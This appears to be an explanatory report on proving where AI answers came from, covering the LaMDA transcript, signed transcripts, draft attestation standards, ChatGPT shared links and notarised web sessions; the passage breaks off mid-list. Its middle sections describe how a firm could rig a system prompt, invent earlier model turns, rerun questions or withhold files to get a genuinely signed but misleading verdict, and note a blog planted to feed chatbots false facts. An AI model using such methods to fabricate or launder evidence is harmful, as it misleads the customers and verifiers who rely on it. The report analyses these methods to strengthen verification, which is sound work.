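# Provenance and attestation for AI outputs: what signed transcripts, run counters and query escrow can and cannot prove

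## What a record of an AI's answer can be asked to prove

The provenance of an AI-generated text is its origin and history: which company's service returned it, which model computed it, from what input, and what people did to it afterwards. An attestation is a signed statement about some part of that history. Both now matter in practice because people offer AI answers as evidence. A company announces that a model reviewed its code, or a mathematician announces that a model found a proof. Dawn's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) describes social media users who asked chatbots to check rumours during that year's four-day conflict between India and Pakistan and got more falsehoods back.

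When someone uses an AI answer as evidence, the claimant is the person or body that presents it to others, and the provider is the party that runs the model and returns its answers. A verifier is anyone who checks the record without having to trust the claimant. Signed transcripts, run counters and query escrow could help the verifier. A signed transcript ties an answer to the party that served it. The other two terms have no settled definitions. Here, a run counter records how many times a model ran within a stated scope and cannot be reset by the claimant. Query escrow means depositing a question, with the rules for using its answer, before the answer exists.

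### The LaMDA interview

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published a conversation with LaMDA, Google's in-house system for building chatbots, as evidence that LaMDA was sentient. In a note at the start of *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), he wrote that he and an unnamed collaborator had combined several chat sessions into one and had edited their own prompts where needed for readability "but never LaMDA's responses".

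An earlier version for readers inside Google, Lemoine's *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, gave a fuller account. The interview drew on four conversations that Lemoine held on 28 March 2022 and five that the collaborator held on 30 March. The two had cut for length, reordered some question-and-answer pairs, and reworded prompts where text from one conversation went into another. In some places they had also joined LaMDA's replies to prompts such as "continue" into a single reply. Every word of a joined reply may still have come from LaMDA, but a reader of the published note would take it for one uninterrupted reply. The "edited" tags mark only the prompts, so the reader can't tell which replies were joined.

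Tiku (2022), in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, reported the story for the Washington Post and tried LaMDA at Lemoine's invitation. She asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it answered that it was "an AI-powered dialog agent" and did not. Lemoine said this was because she had never treated it like a person. After he coached her on phrasing, the second conversation flowed. Google's spokesman told her that the evidence did not support Lemoine's claim. In a further statement, published in Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient*, he added that hundreds of researchers and engineers had conversed with LaMDA and that Google knew of nobody else who had made such claims.

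Neither statement disputed the wording of the transcript, but outsiders could not check even that. One reader of *Alright, so here are my comments…*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, asked in a comment for independent confirmation that the transcript was real, and would have bet on a hoax. The transcript was probably real, but nothing in the published text could have shown that.

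### How an answer comes about

Lemoine and Tiku may both have reported LaMDA's replies accurately. A language model holds no single stored answer to a question. Given some text as input, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

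P(answer | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

One published answer shows that the model can produce it, but is little evidence of how often it does. Suppose the answer can begin only with "Yes", at probability 0.6, or "No", at 0.4. A setting called the temperature, T, widens or narrows the gap between these probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A run is one execution of a model on one input, whether or not anyone sees the result. At T = 1, "No" comes up in about four runs out of ten, at T = 0.5 in about three, and as T approaches zero in almost none.

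In Mind Matters' *Transcript 228 Blake Lemoine Episode 1* (2023), host Robert J. Marks recalls asking GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whether it was sentient. It returned a yes the first time he asked and a no the second, so a genuine screenshot could have shown either answer. Lemoine, his guest, replied that such a model produces the most probable completion of its prompt. That is a little too simple, because a system that always chose the likeliest word would give the same answer to the same input. The anecdote does not settle whether the random draw came out differently or the second question was a different input because it included the first exchange.

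The "context" in the formula includes much more than the user's question. It usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the provider or the maker of an app places before the user's first words. Then come the earlier turns of the conversation, which the model processes afresh for each reply. Near the start of the LaMDA interview, Lemoine assumes in his prompt that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether this is so. Every later reply in that session depended on that sentence. The reader cannot tell which replies those were, because the editors merged nine sessions and moved parts around. The editing could therefore destroy the record of what had produced each reply, even if it left the reply's wording unchanged.

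Other software also stands between the model and the user. *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a short account of the system from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that LaMDA returned the highest-rated of its candidate responses, so a selection took place before anyone saw the output. It also reports that LaMDA could query an outside search system and use the results to compute a new output, which could be a reply or another search.

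Such tool results can decide the answer. Google's *AI Overviews* explains that one of its search engine's AI-written summaries treated "How many rocks should I eat?" as a serious question because almost nothing on the web dealt with the matter except a satirical piece that a geological software company had republished. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), a BBC journalist later produced the same effect on purpose by posting invented facts on a blog, which ChatGPT and Gemini soon repeated as true. After the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published corrections in 2026, it saw answers become more accurate in some respects and less accurate in others. Grok, xAI's chatbot, dropped a false quotation that it had attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly denied that he was mayor.

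Tool results can also help show what the model did. In November 2025 OpenAI researchers published a paper crediting GPT-5 with helping to solve ten problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* recounts that the model had found overlooked solution attempts by searching the internet. A log of its searches would have shown this from the start.

A transcript, in the strict sense, is the full record of an exchange: system prompt, earlier turns, tool results, settings and answer. The user normally sees only the question, the final text, a product name and perhaps some links. A third party who reads a quotation sees even less. Hardly anything that people circulate as an "AI transcript" meets the strict definition.

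### What "the AI said so" asserts

The phrase packs together at least eight claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *Is the text unaltered?* The internal LaMDA document linked to the raw dialogues, so a colleague could compare.
2. *Who served it?* Lemoine gave the hours in which the conversations should appear in Google's logs, and his permission to look them up. That helped only people with access to the logs.
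3. *Which model ran?* He could not say. The chat interface showed a persona labelled "OG LaMDA" and hid the model behind it; he named a colleague who might know.
4. *In what context?* In a companion post, which Euronews (2022) quotes, Lemoine wrote that he and his collaborator had asked LaMDA to make the best case it could for its own sentience. A brief for one side is a different thing from a verdict.
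5. *How many times did the claimant ask?* There were nine conversations behind the one interview. The document gives no count of any that went unused.
6. *Did the claimant fix the question beforehand?* The editors decided afterwards which passages were relevant to sentience and which were tangents.
7. *How much was human work?* People wrote the prompts, chose the passages and set their order.
8. *Is the answer right?*

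A verifier can sometimes settle the last of these while knowing almost nothing about the others. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had developed with the company's model Claude. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that his announcement did not say which version of Claude he had used; the same outlet later described it as an internal one. The proof's validity doesn't depend on the version, or on whether he used Claude at all, because its 17 million lines are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day after the release, the Lean FRO and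 the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified both the proof and the way the code states the problem. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, by Eisenstadt and Metz, Andrew Sutherland of MIT says he verified the proof on his own computer.

Anyone who cites a proof as evidence of what a model such as Claude can do must also account for the human share of the work and the number of attempts. Two months earlier, OpenAI had claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the reported effort as 10,000 AI agents. It also reports a complaint from the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that OpenAI had taken the same route he and Alpöge were already following. Checking the mathematics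 would settle neither point. Johannes Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician, tried to make authorship clear in his paper by labelling each paragraph as human or AI and linking to prompts and transcripts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* argues that the division remains unclear even then, because people write the prompts and select and correct the output.

### A firm and its control software

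Most AI answers that people cite can't be verified with a proof checker. For example, a firm that sells control software for industrial machinery might publish a model's verdict that the software has no critical flaw. If customers can't inspect the code, they have only the verdict, the name of the model and the firm's word.

The model gives a clean verdict in 90% of runs when the software is sound and in 20% of runs when it has a critical flaw. Assume everyone knows both rates, say from trials on software with known flaws, and that each run is an independent draw. The firm knows how many runs it made and what it asked, but its customers do not.

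### Hashes, signatures, commitments and attestations

Nearly every scheme for helping those customers uses the same few tools. One is the *hash*, a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns any text into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. If the firm posts the hash of the model's full review, a customer who later receives the review can hash the file and check whether it matches exactly. Nobody can work out the text from the hash alone, but anyone who suspects that the text is one of a few short phrases can hash each of them and compare. A hash doesn't show where the text came from, because a forged review can be hashed too.

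A provider can vouch for an AI's answer with a *digital signature*, a value that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Suppose the provider signs the sentence "One critical flaw found" and the firm changes "One" to "No". The signature no longer passes the check, and the firm cannot make a new one without the provider's secret key. The firm can sign any text with its own key, but that signature shows only that the firm stands behind the text, so a reader first needs to know whose key was used.

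A *commitment* lets the firm fix a text now and reveal it later. On Monday the firm writes down the question it will ask the model, adds a long random string, and publishes a hash of both. On Friday it reveals the question and the string, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. The firm can't change the question without the hashes failing to match, and the random string keeps outsiders from guessing the question before Friday.

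An *attestation* is a signed statement about how an answer was produced. In March 2026 the blogger meawoppl sketched a simple version in which the provider signs the model's name, a hash of the input, a hash of the output and the time. For the control software, this would amount to "this model returned this verdict on this code at 14:30", and the code itself could stay secret. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft proposed to the internet's standards body but not adopted, describes a similar design. The issuer hashes the request, builds a receipt around the hash and signs it, and a verifier can then check the receipt offline. An earlier version of the draft (Chueayen, 2026) was motivated by the concern that when someone questions an AI decision, the party under question is often the one that kept the record. That party's signature would stop it from quietly changing the record afterwards,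 but not from signing a false record in the first place.

An attestation is thus only as trustworthy as its signer. In *Verifiable AI inference*, vrypan (2026) considers this good enough for many purposes, since people already trust software publishers' signatures in the same way. A more ambitious option is a proof of inference, a mathematical proof that a given model computed a given answer from a given input. It needs no trusted signer, but it still takes a lot of computation for the largest models. In March 2026, meawoppl wrote that no major lab offered even signed outputs, which are easier to provide.

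### What it costs to fake a record

A record is hard to fake when producing a false one takes much more work than producing an honest one. By this measure, an elaborate audit file that takes a month to compile honestly is no harder to fake than a scribbled note if a false file also takes a month.

By this measure, a screenshot is worth nothing. To fake one, the firm asks the model its question as it would for an honest screenshot, but uses the browser's built-in developer tools to type a new answer over the old one before capturing the screen. The edit takes under a minute, and the picture shows no trace of it because the browser draws both texts alike. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab published an example in 2023, a ChatGPT exchange in which the author had replaced the reply in the browser to make this point. By 2026 the forger did not need a browser either. In tests by the technology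 site Notebookcheck, a chatbot asked for fake news graphics produced an image of a whole screen, including the desktop and an open browser window. Documents that might support the identity of the person behind a screenshot have also become easy to fake. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, a supposed whistleblower sent the reporter a plausible employee badge that he had made with Gemini.

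Forged AI answers circulate. In one post, Google complained of a very large number of faked screenshots of its AI summaries, some showing dangerous advice on depression or smoking in pregnancy that Google said had never appeared. It encouraged readers to run the search themselves, but this is a weak test because Google announced more than a dozen changes to the system in the same post. A harmless result the following week would be equally consistent with a forged screenshot and with a real answer that Google had since fixed.

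In November 2026, Business Today's *Google Gemini’s KFC conversation takes an awkward turn* covered screenshots in which Gemini appeared to threaten a user who mentioned ChatGPT. The screenshots had passed 14.7 million views. The outlet asked Gemini about them, and Gemini described them as a staged joke. As the article concedes, this was not independent proof that they were fake, and the test could not show that Gemini would never produce such a line.

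How hard a record is to fake depends on which of the eight claims it has to support. If the provider signs its answers, the firm with the control software can no longer change a bad verdict to a clean one without stealing a key or corrupting the provider. But it can still submit flawed software repeatedly until it gets a clean verdict, which will carry a valid signature.

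## Signed transcripts: tying an answer to the party that served it

If the provider signed the review of the control software, the firm could no longer rewrite the verdict. What else the firm's customers could conclude would depend on which data the provider signed, where the customers got the key to check the signature, and what the firm wrote in its request.

### From request to signed record

The firm's software sends its request as JSON, a text format made of named fields such as the model, the messages and the temperature. Two JSON texts can mean the same thing but have different hashes if one has an extra space, lists its fields in another order or writes 1.0 instead of 1. The signer and the verifier therefore need to agree on one way of writing the text, called a canonical form. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a signing extension for existing AI services that uses a published set of rules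 for this, under which both sides sort the fields, remove extra spaces and write every number in the same way.

*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) has the provider sign the response exactly as sent. If the signature covered only "the text" of the response, two programs might differ on whether to include a refusal or a tool call, and would then return different results for the same valid signature. Under either design, the firm usually has to keep the original response, because a sentence pasted into a brochure will not reproduce the hash.

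The provider hashes the request and the response, writes both hashes into a short record with the model's name, the time and a number for the exchange, and signs the record. For the control software it might look like this, with invented and shortened values:

```
{
  "issuer":        "provider.example",
  "key_id":        "2026-09",
  "model":         "example-model-2026-06-01",
  "exchange_id":   "Yk3vQ0...",
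  "request_hash":  "sha256:41d7e0...",
  "response_hash": "sha256:b90c52...",
  "signed_at":     "2026-09-14T14:30:07Z",
  "signature":     "mT8fWz..."
}
```

The request hash is easy to overlook, and Flores left it out of the first version of the draft, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, dated 3 August 2026. Under that version, the firm could have asked the model what a reviewer writes when code has no critical flaw, received "No critical flaw found", and presented the signed reply as the result of a review. Flores added the hash in the 7 August version with a different attack in mind, in which a middleman replaces the user's question and returns a validly signed answer to the substitute.

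The user's software picks the exchange number at random and the provider copies it into the record, so nobody can show the user an old answer and pass it off as new. If the user is a firm, its customers don't get this protection, because the firm picked the number and can show them any exchange it likes. Guan and Flores both write mainly for users who want protection from anyone between them and the provider. But when a user cites an AI answer as evidence, the verifier needs protection from the user.

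A customer who receives the record, the request and the response would check them as follows:

1. Get the provider's public key from somewhere the firm does not control.
2. Check the signature over all the other fields of the record.
3. Put the firm's copy of the request into canonical form, hash it, and compare the result with the request hash.
4. Do the same with the response.
5. Check that the provider was using this key on the stated date and that it offers a model of this name.
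6. Read the whole request, including the system prompt and any earlier turns.

Software can do everything except the reading almost instantly. In Guan's tests, a check took about half a millisecond for an ordinary response and about one and a half milliseconds for a streamed response that an intermediary had altered. Guan ran the tests on one machine with a simulated provider, so they show little beyond the fact that the arithmetic is fast.

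Having someone read the request is harder to arrange, because the firm wants to keep its code secret. It could show the request to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and give everyone else only the hash. A hash alone doesn't hide a request short enough to guess, though. Guan recommends mixing a random number into the hash, which stops people from recognising the same request in two records. But the AEX record also contains that number, so anyone who holds the record can still test guesses against the hash. To hide a short request, the firm would need to mix in a random string that it keeps secret.

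### Where the key comes from

*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) puts the public key inside the record. This is convenient, but a verifier who relies on the enclosed key alone can be fooled. A forger can generate a new key pair, sign a false record with the private key and enclose the public key, and the signature will pass. Chueayen therefore requires the verifier to compare the enclosed key with one obtained elsewhere.

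Guan has each provider publish its current keys at a fixed address on its own website, where anyone can download them. Flores has a registrar publish a signed list of providers with their keys and models, and each provider also puts a hash of its keys in its DNS records (DNS is the internet's directory of domain names). To pass off a false key, an attacker would have to steal the registrar's signing key and take control of the provider's domain. No such registrar exists yet.

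The provider can also declare in Flores's register that it signs every response. Without this declaration, someone who had altered an answer could remove the signature and claim the provider never signed it. Once the provider has made the declaration, a missing signature is a warning, and a firm that showed an unsigned verdict from that provider would need to explain why the signature is missing.

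### Streamed answers and long conversations

Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece while the model is still producing it, so the provider cannot sign the complete answer until the end. Flores has the provider sign twice. The signature at the start covers the provider, the model and the request, so the user's software can reject a wrong sender before displaying any text. The signature at the end also covers the text of the answer.

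Guan links the pieces in a chain of hashes. Writing H for the hash function and leaving out some fixed labels:

chain₀ = H(request as sent, request as executed)

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁, H(i, pieceᵢ))

The two requests enter the formula as hashes, and the provider signs the last value of the chain. Suppose the review arrives in three pieces: "No critical flaw found", " in the motor module.", " The safety cut-off can fail." If the firm deletes the last piece, the customer's calculation ends at chain₂, but the provider signed chain₃, so the check fails. It also fails if the firm reorders the pieces or merges two of them, so the firm must save the stream as it arrived. Flores's closing signature covers only the joined text, so it doesn't matter how the provider split it.

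Guan also lets the provider sign intermediate values, so that a user whose connection drops can trust the part that arrived. But the firm could then show the signed first two pieces as if they were the entire review. Guan's verifier reports such an answer as truncated, and treats an answer as complete only if the record marks the end of the stream. A customer has to require that mark too.

Each record in a conversation can include the hash of the record before it. If someone alters the second turn, the hash of its record no longer matches the one stored in the third. Chueayen's format has optional fields for this, but the issuer decides whether to fill them in and can leave an exchange out of the chain. Even a complete chain records only one path through the conversation. The firm could ask the fifth question ten times, continue from the answer it liked, and still show an unbroken chain,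 so finding the other nine answers requires a run counter.

### Intermediaries that change the text

Many companies reach a model through a gateway, a service that sits between their software and the provider and may add instructions, remove personal data or choose the model. Any such change alters a hash, so a verifier who rejected every mismatch would reject a lot of honest traffic. Ignoring mismatches would mean missing dishonest changes.

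AEX handles this with a signed receipt for each change. Suppose the gateway adds "Report only flaws that you rate as critical" to the firm's request. It signs a receipt recording that the request with hash A became the request with hash B. The model answers, and the provider signs the hash of that answer, C. The gateway blacks out a password in the answer and signs another receipt, recording that C became D. The customer holds the original request, which matches A, and the final answer, which matches D. The verifier checks every signature and confirms that each change starts from the hash where the previous one ended.

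The customer never needs to see the versions in between. That protects the password, but the customer learns only who changed the text, not what they changed. If the gateway had turned "One critical flaw found" into "No critical flaw found", the receipts would join up equally well. Guan says explicitly that the chain does not show that a change is correct or reasonable. The verifier must trust every signer in the chain, including the firm itself if it runs the gateway.

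Flores considers a gateway that charges a customer for an expensive model but secretly uses a cheap one from the same provider. The gateway can drop the provider's signature, which looks suspicious if the provider signs everything. It can try to forge a signature naming the expensive model, but it lacks the key. Or it can pass on the genuine signature, which names the cheap model. Signed answers would therefore catch this fraud, provided someone reads the model field.

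### Signatures by the provider, a gateway or the claimant

A provider's signature is the most useful to the firm's customers, because the provider returned the answer and normally has no stake in how the firm's software fares. A gateway's signature can cover only what passed through the gateway, and sometimes it covers less. Chueayen's receipt contains a hash of the request, the name of the model and an outcome such as "ALLOWED", which means the gateway let the request through to the provider. It has no hash of the answer, and the format does not permit extra fields, so the firm could attach a valid receipt to any verdict it wrote.

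The firm's own software can also sign. A developer's post, *I built a cryptographic audit receipt for Claude Mythos*, presents AetherProof, a tool whose receipts are supposed to prove which model ran and what it produced. In the example, the caller gives the tool both the text of a finding and the model's name, "claude-mythos-preview". Someone who typed the finding by hand would get a receipt that passes the same check. The receipt shows that the record has not changed since the caller's software signed it. That has some value in a later dispute over what the firm originally published, but it is no evidence that Claude Mythos, or any other model, was involved.

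The same caution applies to *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), a proposal in which an AI agent signs the hashes of its input and output along with the names of the model and the tool. Whoever runs the agent controls what it signs. The proposal uses a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, which is an advantage for records that must last for decades. Guan, Flores and Chueayen all use Ed25519, a more common method, and Chueayen acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge Ed25519 signatures.

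### What exists

Most of these designs are proposals. The papers by Flores and Chueayen and the AFiR profile are Internet-Drafts, and none has become a standard. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and a draft lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. Another draft, by Sharif, covers a model from its training data to its signed outputs.

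Some smaller services do sign their responses. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* explains how to check the signature that comes with every response from the company's EigenAI service. The signed message consists of a network number, the model's name, the text of all the messages in the request, and the answer, joined without separators. In EigenLabs' example, the messages "Hello" and "World" and the answer "AI response here" become "HelloWorldAI response here".

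If the service works as described, the signature doesn't fix where the prompt ends and the answer begins. The firm could send "Review this code. No critical flaw found. " and get back "Understood.", then tell its customers that the prompt was "Review this code. " and the answer was "No critical flaw found. Understood." The joined text is the same, so the signature is still valid. The signature also doesn't cover which messages came from the user and which were supposedly earlier replies. Hashing the request and the answer separately, as Guan does, removes the boundary problem.

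Anthropic already signs one part of Claude's output. Claude can write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic's service returns this reasoning to developers in "thinking blocks", each with a signature. Developers send these blocks back with the next request, and Anthropic checks that nobody has changed them. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records several hours on 23 January when requests failed this check because of supposedly invalid signatures. While working on a fix, Anthropic told customers not to mix traffic between its own service and those of Amazon and Google, which also offer Claude.

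These signatures are for Anthropic's own use. An outsider might be able to test a thinking block by including it in a request and seeing whether Anthropic's service rejects it, but the company doesn't offer this as a verification method. The test also wouldn't verify the answer that followed the reasoning.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 put a watermark in their text and signed "Content Credentials" in supported files. Text watermarks are separate evidence and don't tie an answer to a request. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* lets anyone look for the signed credential in an image, but not in text. If it finds one, the file may have been made or processed with Claude. The firm could ask Claude to draw a certificate with the words "No critical flaw found" and publish it with a genuine credential,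 even if Claude had never seen the code.

As of August 2026, no large laboratory appears to sign ordinary text answers so that outsiders can check them. Flores wrote that month of knowing no provider that signed its responses. Flores could have missed a small service such as EigenAI, but could hardly have missed a signature on every answer from ChatGPT or Claude.

Users have asked for a way to tie an answer to the party that served it. In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user explains that every API response has an ID, but only the customer who made the request can use it to retrieve the response. A third party who receives the ID, a screenshot or a hash still has to trust the customer. The user would have accepted a page on OpenAI's website that displayed the response. A second thread, also called *Feature Request*, asks OpenAI and Anthropic to sign every reply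 so that services that resell access cannot alter or degrade the answers. The forum automatically closed that thread after 22 hours.

### How to get a genuine signature on a misleading answer

Forging a provider's signature without its key is practically impossible, but the firm can get the provider to sign a sentence of the firm's choosing for the price of one answer. The firm writes "Whatever the user sends, reply: No critical flaw found" in the system prompt, then submits the code. Every automatic check passes, because the model did produce the verdict and the provider did serve it. A customer who reads the full request will see the trick, but one who sees only the code, the answer and a valid signature can't detect it.

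AEX gives the firm a subtler way to do this. Guan lets the sender choose which fields of the request the hash covers, so that a gateway can add a tracking number without breaking the match. Some AI services put the system prompt in its own field, which the firm could leave out. The hash also covers the choice of fields, so the firm can't misstate that choice afterwards, but customers have to know to demand a record of the whole request. Flores avoids this problem by always hashing the entire request.

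Neither design covers instructions that the provider adds after the request arrives. These instructions help produce the answer, and providers may have good reasons to add them, but the signed record will match whether or not they exist.

Invented earlier turns are harder to spot, even when the full request is available. Many services keep no memory between requests, so the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time, including the model's previous replies, and can change those replies. The firm can therefore write an earlier "reply" in which the model reports that it has read all forty files and found nothing critical, and then ask for a one-line summary. The model writes the summary, and the provider signs it together with a hash of the entire conversation.

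That hash proves that the model received the invented turn as input, but not that the model wrote it. To find out whether it did, the customer needs a separate signed record of each reply attributed to the model, and has to check that the text in the later request matches the earlier record. Anthropic's signatures on thinking blocks guard against the same manipulation, but only for the reasoning and only on the company's own behalf.

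The firm may also leave files out, for example by submitting the thirty-seven it is confident about and withholding three. Nothing in the record would be false, and the request would look like a reasonable question about good code. To notice the gap, a customer or auditor has to know what the complete software contains and compare it with what the firm sent.

Tool results present a similar difficulty, because a model that can run programs or search the web may base its verdict on the results. Flores supplies rules for signing the two most common kinds of streamed response, but the rules cover only the text of the answer, not the model's instructions to its tools or its intermediate reasoning. If the review says "all tests passed", the signature covers that sentence but does not show which tests the model ran, or whether it ran any.

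### Stolen keys and false model names

A thief who obtains the provider's key can sign anything and put any date on it. Flores therefore distinguishes keys that a provider has routinely retired from keys that may have been stolen. Signatures made before a key was retired remain valid. If the provider reports the key as compromised, no signature ever made with it can be trusted, because nobody can tell the provider's old signatures from the thief's backdated ones.

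Providers can make theft harder by keeping the key in hardware that signs with it but never releases it. But a provider could still abuse the rule by claiming that its key had been stolen after it signed an embarrassing answer. Outsiders, Flores admits, "cannot distinguish a genuine compromise from a convenient one". The claim would invalidate every answer signed with that key, so it would badly hurt a provider that uses one key for millions of answers but do little harm to one that uses a new key every hour.

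Flores advises anyone who may need a signature later to save the result of the check together with that day's list of keys. A public log that nobody can edit would be better, since everyone could see when the provider's account changed, but Flores leaves this to future work. An outside timestamp would help with real thefts. If an independent authority recorded the signed review in September and the thief got the key in November, the thief cannot have forged it. The date in the record can't replace an outside timestamp because, as Chueayen points out, the issuer chooses that date.

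A provider can also sign a record that names the wrong model. The customer's checks will all pass, since they show only that the provider asserted the name. This sometimes happens without dishonesty, because providers often offer a model under a general name and change which version the name refers to from time to time. A signature on the general name shows at most that one of those versions answered, and the rates of right and wrong verdicts that customers rely on may have been measured on another. Flores recommends that providers register a separate name for each fixed version.

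### The word of the party under suspicion

A provider's signed statement that it ran the model it was paid for is still only the provider's own word. Flores accepts that the signature does nothing to detect a lie, but argues that it makes it harder for the provider to deny later that it made the claim, as it could if the claim were unsigned. A customer who was deceived can keep the signed statement and show it to a court or to other customers.

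The more likely a provider is to be caught lying about which model it used, the more signed transcripts deter it. If a former employee or a leaked log later reveals that the provider had used a cheaper model for six months, thousands of customers will hold signed proof of what it told them. The signatures don't expose the lie, so they work best alongside another way of discovering it, such as testing the service from outside. Ruling out a false claim from the start would take a proof that doesn't depend on trusting the provider.

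The objection also has less force in many practical cases, because the provider isn't the suspect. The firm's customers mainly worry that the firm invented or altered the verdict, and a provider that sells answers to everyone has little reason to help with that. In the LaMDA affair, Google even had a reason not to help Lemoine, because it disputed his conclusion. Its signature on the raw conversations would therefore have been excellent evidence that the words were real. But when Anthropic's staff present a proof that Claude helped write, the claimant and the provider belong to the same company, so Anthropic's signature would add very little to the announcement.

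### Why the large laboratories do not sign

Signing an answer takes little computation, so people have looked to the laboratories' interests to explain why they don't do it. One suggestion is that signing would lose them repeat sales. Today, someone who doubts a published answer may pay to ask the question again, whereas a signed answer can be passed on and convince everyone who receives it. This is conjecture based on the companies' incentives, not on any statement by them. It also seems a weak motive, because most customers ask about their own documents and code, and nobody else has those answers to pass on. Signed answers might even attract buyers who need evidence.

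Liability is a more plausible concern, though equally conjectural. If a model gives dangerous advice about a machine, the injured party would hold a transcript signed by the provider. But the provider may well have logs of the exchange, which a court could order it to produce, so the injured party could often prove the same facts without a signature, though less easily.

In the OpenAI forum thread, one participant opposed the request on practical grounds. They said that OpenAI's models run on thousands of servers around the world, some belonging to other companies, and that a secret key stored on all of them would not stay secret for long. OpenAI would also need a system for delegating and revoking keys, and the participant saw no way for it to earn money from the effort. The user who made the request replied that a separate, well-guarded service could sign the responses after the servers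 produced them. That seems a good answer to the security problem, but it doesn't address the lack of revenue. Nothing in the thread identifies either view as OpenAI's.

The closest thing to documentary evidence is about users' reactions to watermarks. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI dropped a plan to watermark ChatGPT's text after almost 30% of users in a company survey said they would use the service less if its text were watermarked. Those users may have feared that teachers or employers would detect their use of AI. A signature in a separate record doesn't create that risk, because anyone who copies the text can leave the record behind.

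Signatures would matter more for conversations that leak. A person whose private exchange with a chatbot appears online can now say that someone made it up, and a provider's signature would remove that defence. Courts don't always require signatures, however. According to *A Federal Judge Just Ruled Your AI Chats Are Evidence*, a post promoting a specification for AI audit logs, a US federal judge held in February 2026 that legal privilege did not protect documents a fraud defendant had prepared with Claude.

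Both Guan and the user on OpenAI's forum would let people choose whether to create this evidence. Under AEX, the provider signs only on request, so a private conversation need never carry a signature. The forum user would have settled for a page on OpenAI's own site. The customer could also withdraw that evidence later by revoking the link, which isn't possible with a signed record once it has been copied.

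## Evidence of origin when the provider does not sign

OpenAI already offers something close to the page that the user on its forum asked for, but only for ChatGPT conversations, not API responses. A ChatGPT user can create a shared link, and anyone who opens it loads the conversation from OpenAI's site. If the firm with the control software sends its customers such a link, they can rule out that the firm typed the verdict into its browser.

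### Shared links

Customers get this assurance only if they open the link themselves and check that the address belongs to ChatGPT. A screenshot of the shared page is no stronger evidence than any other screenshot.

The page also leaves out more than customers may assume. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account shows a snapshot of the conversation from when the user created or last updated the link. If the firm then asked "Are you sure?" and the model found a flaw, that exchange would not appear. The user can also share a single response, so customers might see the verdict but not the question. Only members of the same workspace can open a link from a business account, so a firm that uses ChatGPT Business couldn't show its customers a conversation this way.

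Custom instructions are directions that a user writes once and ChatGPT applies to every chat. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, people who open a shared link do not see them. ChatGPT can also draw on its memory of the user, which may include past chats, stored files and connected services such as Gmail. Below a response, it sometimes lists the personal material it used, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that this list may be incomplete and that shared links omit it.

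The firm could therefore use its custom instructions to tell the model to report no critical flaws, and the shared page would show only the code and the reply. With a signed transcript, a customer can at least demand the full request.

The firm can remove the page at any time by deleting the link, the conversation or the account. It can also update the snapshot, so a customer who returns later may find a different page. A customer who has continued the conversation in their own account keeps a copy, but can't easily prove to anyone else that it is faithful. An independent web archive could preserve the page if someone saved it in time, but readers would then have to trust the archive. A dead link is weak evidence of dishonesty, because people also delete links when they tidy up an account or leave a job.

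### Notarised web sessions

A customer who opens the link can be confident that the page came from OpenAI because TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard encryption for websites, protects the connection. But TLS doesn't let the customer prove this to anyone else.

When a TLS session begins, the website proves its identity with a digital signature, and the website and the browser agree on shared secret keys. The website does not sign the data it sends afterwards. It attaches to each piece of data a tag computed from the data and one of the shared keys. The browser recomputes the tag, and if the two match, the sender must have had the key. Since the browser didn't send the data, the website must have. A third party can't draw this conclusion, because the user also had the key and could have written the data and computed a matching tag. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) describes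 this problem and a way around it that needs no change to the website.

Zhang and colleagues' solution keeps the user from holding the whole key. A notary, which they call the verifier, joins the session at the start. The website gets the complete key for the tags, while the user and the notary each get a random share. If the key were a number from 0 to 99, the user might hold 61 and the notary 76. These add up to 137, and dropping the hundreds gives the key, 37. The user learns nothing about the key from their own share, because the notary's could be any number. The session looks ordinary to the website.

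The session then runs as follows:

1. The firm's software and the notary's jointly compute the tag for the request, by a method that reveals neither share to the other side.
2. The website returns the encrypted answer with a tag that it computed from the whole key.
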